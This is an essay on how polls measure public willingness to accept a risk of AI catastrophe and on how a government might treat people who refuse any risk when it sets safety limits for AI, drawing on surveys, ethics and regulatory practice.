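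Far fewer people choose a complete stop when a poll offers a milder option. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, gave Americans four options for the pace of AI development. Thirty percent chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from a survey in the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

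The difference between 48% for a pause and 30% for a stop may be partly due to the wording, because a pause sounds more temporary. But some of Politico's respondents who chose a pause would probably have chosen a slowdown if it had been offered. Baron and Leshner similarly found that people sound less absolute when they have more answers to choose from. So if SARA's respondents could only accept or refuse its bargain, we don't know how many of the half who refused would have chosen a slower and safer version of the same technology.

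The latest of these polls, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, found that 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 8 October 2026). About 80% said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same about promoting innovation. Respondents could give both goals the top rating, so these answers don't show which they would choose if they had to.

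Some polls do mention a drawback of caution. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful development, to manage the risks, and rapid development, to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 80% preferred careful development and 20% preferred rapid development. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% said yes.

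| Poll | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Care, or speed to stay ahead of countries like China | 80% care, 20% speed |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Four options, including stopping and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64%, 27% and 8% |

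The downsides in these questions are vague. Voters who prefer care may not believe it would let China win, and those who accept a slowdown may not expect to lose anything by it. No respondent had to give up a cure or 20 years of life. The polls show that many people want more caution, but not how much they would sacrifice for it.

Both the AP-NORC and the Fox News polls found younger people more cautious than older ones. This partly fits self-interest, since young people have more years to lose and an 85-year-old can't wait long for a medical breakthrough. But the age gap has other possible causes, such as fear for jobs. Fox News also found that mothers were among the groups more inclined to go slowly, while fathers were among those more inclined to forge ahead. Both have children who will have to live with the results, so concern for future people doesn't explain this difference well, and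 neither does self-interest.

### Fearing extinction and voting on something else

Few people treat the risk of extinction as an urgent political issue, although someone who would refuse any such risk might be expected to. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered American voters by the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters surveyed listed AI as one of their two most important issues.

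Twenty-five percent of voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI among their top issues, so only about 2% thought it likely and did rank AI. Roughly one in 14 voters who expected extinction therefore made AI a priority. About two-thirds of the voters who prioritized AI must have had something else in mind, such as jobs.

Voters may really fear an AI catastrophe even if they put the price of groceries first. Jain argues that they treat the danger as theoretical until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can change quickly when they do. Some may also list only issues on which they think politicians can make a difference. In May 2026, two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure the appropriate use of AI, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026).

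People can also rank AI low as an issue and still refuse the risk. Most people would refuse to sell a kidney, but they don't spend much time thinking about the organ trade. Refusing requires no sacrifice until someone makes an offer, whereas choosing AI as a top issue means leaving out housing or health care. The Argument's survey suggests that many people who expect extinction don't act as though preventing it would justify every sacrifice. That is evidence against reading their answers as placing infinite value on human survival, but much weaker evidence against a rule such as "do not gamble with everyone's life", which a person can obey without campaigning for it.

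In Australia too, many people who refuse to risk an AI catastrophe probably don't believe that they face one. Only 25% of Roy Morgan's respondents thought that AI presented a risk of human extinction in the next 20 years, about half the share who refused a 1% risk of catastrophe in SARA. The samples and questions differ, though, and a catastrophe may be something less than extinction.

### Asking refusers for their reasons

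Noetel's article gives some people's reasons for not using AI, most often privacy (57%) and distrust of the companies (32%). It doesn't give anyone's reasons for refusing the 1% risk. The American polls can't supply those reasons, because their respondents were never asked to accept such a risk.

In a discussion of the team's previous survey, *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, one of SARA's researchers wrote that they didn't know whether people would have answered differently if the questions had made the trade-offs clearer. The same researcher suggested that people like technology but want the government to remove the biggest threats, and pointed out that Australians support both buying nuclear submarines and banning nuclear weapons. If this is right, some people refuse the 1% risk to express a view about what the government's job is. They might answer differently if asked about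 a treatment for themselves with the same risk and the same 20 years.

A better survey would vary the offer between similar groups, as in the factory example earlier. If 50% refused the original bargain but 20% refused a risk of 1 in 10,000, the highest risk that most of the original refusers would accept would lie between those two levels. If refusals fell from 50% to 30% when people read that independent scientists had confirmed the risk and that everyone would get the benefits, doubts about the offer would account for 20 percentage points of the refusals, although people don't always believe assurances in surveys.

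A choice experiment could vary all of these features at once. Each card would show two paths for AI that differ in the risk of catastrophe, the years of life gained, the length of any delay and who benefits, plus the option of not building advanced AI at all. The researchers should report how many people chose not to build it on every card, and ask them why. They should also question people who chose an AI path on every card, since someone who would take a 20% risk of extinction for a small benefit may have misunderstood the question as badly as someone who refused a tiny risk.

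## Should refusals count when a limit on AI risk is set?

Suppose a government wants to ban AI systems whose chance of causing a catastrophe is above some limit. To find out what the public would tolerate, it asks 1,000 people for the highest risk they would accept in return for 20 more years of life. Of these, 420 would accept 1%, another 380 would accept 1 in 10,000 but no more, and 200 would accept no risk at all. The limit then depends on what the government does with the 200 refusals:

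| Treatment of the 200 refusals | Resulting limit |
|---|---|
| Delete them and take the median of everyone else | 1% |
| Treat them as very strict limits and take the median of all 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Count them as votes, and choose the highest risk that a majority accepts | 1 in 10,000 |
| Treat each one as a veto | No risk at all |

Each treatment has serious defenders, or at least a serious argument behind it.

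### Setting refusals aside

The case for ignoring absolute answers is that policy has to trade some values against others. Baron points out that if a government added up everyone's values and a few people placed an infinite value on forests, those few would decide the outcome. Nobody would be allowed to cut down a tree, and everyone else would pay more for houses and furniture.

Absolute values can also conflict. Baron's example is the yew tree, which provides a cancer drug. If some people hold that nobody may cut down yews and others hold that patients have an absolute right to the drug, both sides face an infinite loss, so it makes no difference whether a thousand or a million people side with the patients.

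Lim and Baron apply the same reasoning to budgets. A country that spent all its money on saving species would have nothing left for other things that people also refuse to trade. They cite Robert Jervis, a political scientist who thought people avoid trade-offs because they want to believe that all good things go together. He thought the resulting policies often fail to reach any of their goals because they spread resources too thinly.

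These arguments show that the 200 refusers shouldn't automatically get their way, but not that the government should ignore their answers. Deleting those answers produces a limit of 1%, which 58% of the sample rejected. Baron himself doesn't recommend deletion and treats protected values as an unsolved research problem. He also notes that they cause less trouble in a referendum, where only the median matters and someone with an infinite value has one vote like anyone else.

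A referendum ignores how much each person has to gain or lose, and so does the median of the 800 people who remain after refusals are deleted. In a referendum, 51% of voters who would slightly prefer to avoid a small risk can outvote 49% who will die without the cures that AI might bring. This is a good reason not to rely on a median alone, but it applies equally whether or not refusals are deleted.

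### Counting refusals as very high values

The government could instead assume that refusers value safety very highly, but not infinitely. This fits the evidence that many people who say "never" will accept a small enough risk. It also makes the median easy to calculate, because assigning refusers any limit below 1 in 10,000 gives the same result.

Cost-benefit analysis uses averages, so the analyst needs an actual price for the refusers. The main objection to this approach is that she has to invent one, and her invention may decide the outcome. But she can work backwards instead. Suppose an AI project would give each of the 1,000 people benefits worth $5,000 and expose them all to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. The 800 people who name a price want $1,000 each on average. If C is the average price of the 200 refusers, the benefits exceed the compensation when

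800 × $1,000 + 200 × C < 1,000 × $5,000, which gives C < $21,000

A price of $21,000 for this risk implies a value of a statistical life of $210 million, about 20 times the EPA's default. The analyst can publish that figure and let officials judge whether the refusers are likely to care that much, which is more honest than choosing a cap and reporting only the final average.

The method is less useful for large risks. As Jones-Lee showed in his argument about compensation, someone who readily accepts money for a 1 in 10,000 risk might reasonably refuse any sum for a 15% risk. A cap would then misrepresent her, because she has no price to estimate. It would also misrepresent anyone who rejects the idea of putting a price on the risk.

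### Counting refusals as political judgements

The philosopher Mark Sagoff, in *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), distinguishes what people want as consumers from what they think is right as citizens. He asked his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Many of them would have enjoyed the resort and few expected to visit the wilderness, but nearly all of them opposed the plan. An economist who looked only at how much they would spend on skiing would have concluded that they supported it.

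Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that we should value different things in different ways. We respect people and use commodities, and a price is appropriate only for things we use. Cass Sunstein makes a similar argument about law in *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law* (1994). On this view, some of the 200 refusers may mean that nobody should offer longer lives in return for a gamble with everyone's survival. The government should treat this as a political claim and respond with arguments and votes.

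Lim and Baron compare protected values to what the philosopher Judith Andre calls "blocked exchanges", things that nobody may buy or sell, such as criminal justice. Judges don't ask what defendants would pay to be acquitted, and nobody thinks they are ignoring useful data by not asking.

This approach suits a limit on AI risk better than it suits the value of a statistical life, which agencies apply to many different rules. A limit on AI risk is a single policy, and people can reasonably judge it as a whole, including who profits and who decides.

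But a government that refuses to use prices still has to make trade-offs. Suppose a country of 330 million people tightens its limit on the risk of extinction from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. This prevents about 32,700 deaths on average. If the stricter limit costs $1 trillion in lost growth, the country implicitly pays about $31 million per death prevented.

Sunstein would reply that people can have good reasons for choosing between incommensurable goods without first measuring them on a common scale. On this view, the $31 million is a result of the decision, not the reason for it. That is fair, but officials should still look at the figure, because otherwise they might spend $31 million to prevent one death from AI while refusing to spend $1 million to prevent a death on the roads.

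Answering as a citizen doesn't always make people less willing to trade. Baron describes a study by Nord in which people judged how hospitals should choose whom to treat. When they imagined being patients, they wanted hospitals to treat the sickest people first, however little the treatment would help, but as policymakers they also considered how much each patient would improve. A survey about AI should tell people which role to answer in, because the role may affect how many refuse to trade.

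### Counting refusals as withheld consent

A citizen whose side loses a vote usually has to accept the result, but if a surgeon needs your permission to operate, your neighbours can't vote to give it for you. Sven Ove Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, though other considerations can override it. An AI developer who takes a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone imposes that risk on billions of people who never agreed to it and can't move away, as they could from a dangerous factory.

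One objection is that if everyone had a veto, almost nothing would be legal. Suppose each resident of a town of 1,000 is 99.9% likely to consent to a new bus route, independently of the others. The chance that they all consent is about 37%. In a town of 10,000, it is about 1 in 22,000.

Hansson avoids this result by allowing people to impose a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person at risk. Ordinary traffic arguably meets this condition. Advanced AI might too if its benefits reached everyone who bore the risk and the same rules applied to every developer, but it would not if a few companies kept the profits while everyone shared the danger.

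Hansson's test is difficult to apply because someone has to decide whether the system works to a refuser's advantage. Letting her decide gives her back her veto, but her consent no longer matters much if the government decides. The test is more useful as a burden of proof. The 200 refusals wouldn't stop the project by themselves, but the developer would have to show what the refusers gain from it and why the terms are fair. Even then, the test doesn't determine whether the limit should be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million.

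### Strict limits without infinite values

Governments can justify much more caution without settling this dispute. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports far more spending on prevention. They begin with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk from engineered pandemics, and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. If the risk is the same in every decade, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of these catastrophes in the next ten years, which is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

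Shulman and Thornley then consider a set of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, including vaccine research, nuclear diplomacy and up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. They think these measures would cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion of the world's nine billion or fewer people, so the measures would save at least

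0.1% × 5/9 × 330 million = about 180,000 American lives

on average. At $7 million each, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, these lives are worth about $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the argument doesn't depend on concern for future generations. It also ignores everyone who lives outside the United States.

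The weakest step is the 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley call plausible but don't try to prove. The spending on AI would be worthwhile with a much smaller reduction, though. On the same assumptions, $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

Shulman and Thornley also think that voters would accept this policy. They contrast it with a policy that gives overwhelming moral weight to the loss of future generations, which could demand extreme sacrifices for tiny cuts in risk. A government that insisted on those sacrifices would lose most of its support, and the same is probably true of one that placed infinite value on avoiding extinction.

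Their argument is about spending, but similar arithmetic can support a limit. Suppose an AI project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, and the government could require a limit of 1 in 10,000. The stricter limit would save 297,000 American lives on average, worth about $2.1 trillion at $7 million each. An economist with no protected values should support it if it costs the country less than that. If it costs more, perhaps because it delays valuable medicines, its supporters need another argument.

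Regulators in other industries have also adopted strict limits without claiming that life has infinite value. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) identifies three main ways of choosing an acceptable risk: looking at the risks people take in daily life, copying other industries, and doing cost-benefit analysis. Most regulators seem to have copied other industries, so many use the same limit for an individual's risk of death, 1 in a million per year. If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, the same rule would limit the yearly risk of catastrophe to 1 in a million. The 1% risk that half of SARA's respondents refused is 10,000 times as large.

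Limits for accidents that kill many people at once can be much stricter. The Dutch nuclear industry uses this formula for an accident that kills 10 × N people:

highest acceptable probability per year = (1/100,000) ÷ N²

Under this formula, an accident that kills 1,000 people must be 10,000 times less likely than one that kills ten. For eight billion deaths, it would allow a probability of about 1 in 64 billion trillion a year. The formula wasn't designed for human extinction, and nobody could check whether an AI system met such a limit.

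Copying limits from other industries is also difficult because regulators disagree. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the country and industry. AI might bring much larger benefits than these industries, which could justify a higher limit. Koessler and colleagues therefore think a systematic cost-benefit analysis may be necessary for AI, although few regulators have done one.

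They also say that regulators should consider a technology's benefits when they choose a limit, but not when they enforce it. This distinction helps explain how a strict limit can come from weighing costs and benefits. An inspector who finds that a reactor is too dangerous should close it, however much electricity it produces. Her refusal to consider the electricity looks like a protected value, but the people who wrote her rule had already weighed the benefits against the risk.

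### What each motive calls for

The 200 refusers in the invented survey probably have several different reasons, and a limit is the right response to only some of them.

People who distrust AI developers are asking for oversight. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared AI with nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines. In those industries, public agencies decide what risk is acceptable and companies must show that they meet the standard. In AI, as of late 2024, companies decided for themselves what was acceptable, and governments could test their systems only if the companies agreed. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) report in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that new laws increasingly require companies to have safety frameworks, but that the companies' thresholds are still ad hoc and poorly justified.

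Suppose 60 of the refusers would accept a 1 in 10,000 risk if independent inspectors could shut the system down. The government shouldn't count them as accepting the risk until those inspectors exist. It would be cheating to promise oversight in the survey, use the answers to raise the limit, and then let the companies inspect themselves.

People who don't believe the scenario need better information. Baron points out that he can't say what saving ten sea otters from an oil spill is worth to him without knowing how they would die and how their deaths would affect other animals. He suggests giving respondents summaries of expert opinion. When DeKay and McClelland did this for endangered species, people relied less on superficial features, such as how much a species resembled humans. A summary about AI could explain how a catastrophe might happen, which cures experts expect, and how long those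 cures might take without advanced AI.

However, the people who disbelieve the stated risk may be right. Koessler and colleagues warn that estimates of AI risk are unreliable and that companies have an incentive to understate the risk. An honest summary would include this warning, and the government could add a margin of safety. For example, if the true risk might be ten times the estimate, a government that sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 should require an estimate no higher than 1 in 100,000.

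Surveys should use a different measure for people who object to valuing risk in money. These people may be willing to compare the risk of catastrophe with years of delay or with lives that new medicines would save. Their answers could support a limit on expected deaths but shouldn't go into an average dollar value.

If people still refuse after all these changes, they have given the government a reason to set a strict limit. How strict it should be depends on whether they respond to the size of the risk. Someone who refuses a risk of 1 in 10,000 but accepts 1 in 10 million has said roughly where the limit should be. No government can satisfy a person who refuses any risk, since even a ban wouldn't reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe to zero.

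One way to use these answers is to set two limits on risk, as Britain does for nuclear plants. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the risk of death is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between two limits like these, regulators typically require operators to keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth. For AI, persistent refusals could help set the upper limit, above which a risk would be unacceptable however much it cost to reduce. Ordinary willingness to pay could then guide decisions about risks between the limits.

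### Refusing to wait for a cure

A father whose daughter has a fatal disease may refuse to delay AI by a single day if he thinks it could cure her. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that very cautious regulation could deprive people of cures and other technologies that would improve and extend their lives. A government that counts refusals to accept a risk should also count refusals to accept a delay. If it surveys people only about the risk, it will miss the refusals to accept a delay.

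Some people will distinguish the two refusals by a rule against causing deaths, because developers would cause a catastrophe whereas the disease kills without their help. The father may instead follow a rule that obliges him to rescue people, and he could add that a government that bans a cure is not just standing by.

This is Baron's problem of the yew tree again, and money won't solve it. Comparing lives with lives might help. Suppose a one-year delay would cost a million lives by postponing new medicines, and a catastrophe would kill eight billion people. The delay saves more lives than it costs, on average, if it reduces the chance of a catastrophe by more than

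1 million ÷ 8 billion = 1 in 8,000

Both groups could discuss this figure without putting a price on anyone's life, because it turns a taboo trade-off into a tragic one. It won't satisfy everyone, since the father has every reason to care more about his daughter than about a statistical average, and others will say that extinction is much worse than eight billion separate deaths. But both groups could at least ask experts whether a year's delay is likely to reduce the risk by that much.

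### Do proposals for AI thresholds include the public?

Researchers who write about AI thresholds usually want the public to have some say, but they give few details. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to choose an acceptable risk, and they call for a discussion about what society is willing to accept. Yet two of the three usual methods they describe, copying other industries and observing daily behaviour, don't involve asking the public. The third, cost-benefit analysis, may use surveys, but analysts often delete refusals.

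*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites proposals to base these decisions partly on public input, for example through panels of people from different groups. It also notes that methods for involving affected people remain limited or underused.

Experts seem lukewarm about asking the general public. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024, using a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The experts firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43). They preferred panels that included governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). They were then asked whose views should inform the thresholds:

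| Source of input | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Academic and research institutions | 1.43 |
| Civil society organisations | 1.28 |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 1.19 |
| AI companies | 1.12 |
| People most affected by the risks | 1.04 |
| The public | 0.66 |

The experts supported hearing from the public, but less than they supported hearing from the companies the thresholds are meant to restrain. They also agreed strongly that conflicts of interest could influence the process (1.54). Distinguishing affected people from the public makes sense for a biased hiring program, but not for extinction, which would affect everyone.

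Some participants worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. This is a good reason not to ask a random group of citizens to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but it has little bearing on whether to ask them how high a chance they would tolerate, since expertise in computer science doesn't settle that question.

Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that citizens' assemblies are well suited to saying how much risk society should bear, but not to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed, expertise and sometimes secrecy. Xiyue adds that an assembly could decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency and judge afterwards whether they acted legitimately.

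*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) already gives credit to companies that consult the public or regulators about acceptable risk. One framework scored 0% on this criterion because the assessors found no evidence that the company had consulted either.

The law also leaves room for a public decision about the maximum acceptable probability of a catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues explain that California and New York require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, defined as those that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. This definition specifies how severe the harm must be, but it doesn't set a maximum probability.

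Most companies could not apply the public's answer directly, because they set thresholds for what a model can do, such as automating a cyberattack, rather than for the chance that it will kill people. Koessler and colleagues suggest using risk limits to help choose these capability thresholds. For example, a citizens' panel could recommend a limit of 1 in a million a year, and experts could then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that limit and what safeguards would bring it back down.

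### A survey that lets people refuse

A government could use a large survey to count the refusals and a randomly selected citizens' panel to examine the reasons for them. It would need both. If 5% of the public refuse every offer, a panel of 50 people has about a 1 in 13 chance of including no refusers at all. The procedure could have six steps:

1. Permit refusal. The form should include "no risk at all", "no delay at all" and "I don't want to answer this", as well as a range of numbers.
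2. Ask everyone for their reasons, including people who accept the risk. An accepter may have assumed that the government would never allow anything dangerous.
3. Vary the size of the risk, perhaps from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 million, and start different people at different points so that the first number doesn't influence everyone in the same way.
4. Replace money with something else. Some people could weigh the risk against years of delay, and others against lives that earlier cures would save.
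5. Ask again after discussion. Panel members should hear from experts who disagree with each other, and question people who accept the risk as closely as people who refuse it. They should then answer in private, so that nobody has to please the group.
6. Report the refusers separately, with their reasons, the smallest risk they turned down, and the limit that results with and without them.

Suppose the panel's discussions reached everyone in the invented survey, and the researchers kept each improvement to the offer when they added the next. The 200 refusals might shrink like this:

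| Offer | People who still refuse, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| A 1 in 10,000 risk for 20 more years of life | 200 |
| Independent inspectors and benefits for everyone | 130 |
| Cures that would also save other people's lives sooner | 90 |
| A risk of 1 in 10 million | 60 |
| The same offer, a week after discussion | 50 |

In this example, 70 people changed their answer because of better oversight and fairer sharing, 40 because the project would save other people sooner, and 30 because the risk was smaller. The government should treat the first 70 as supporters only if it provides the inspectors and shares the benefits. The last 50 refused a risk of 1 in 10 million even on the best terms available. Parliament may still overrule them, as it may overrule people who refuse any delay, but it should publish both numbers and explain why.
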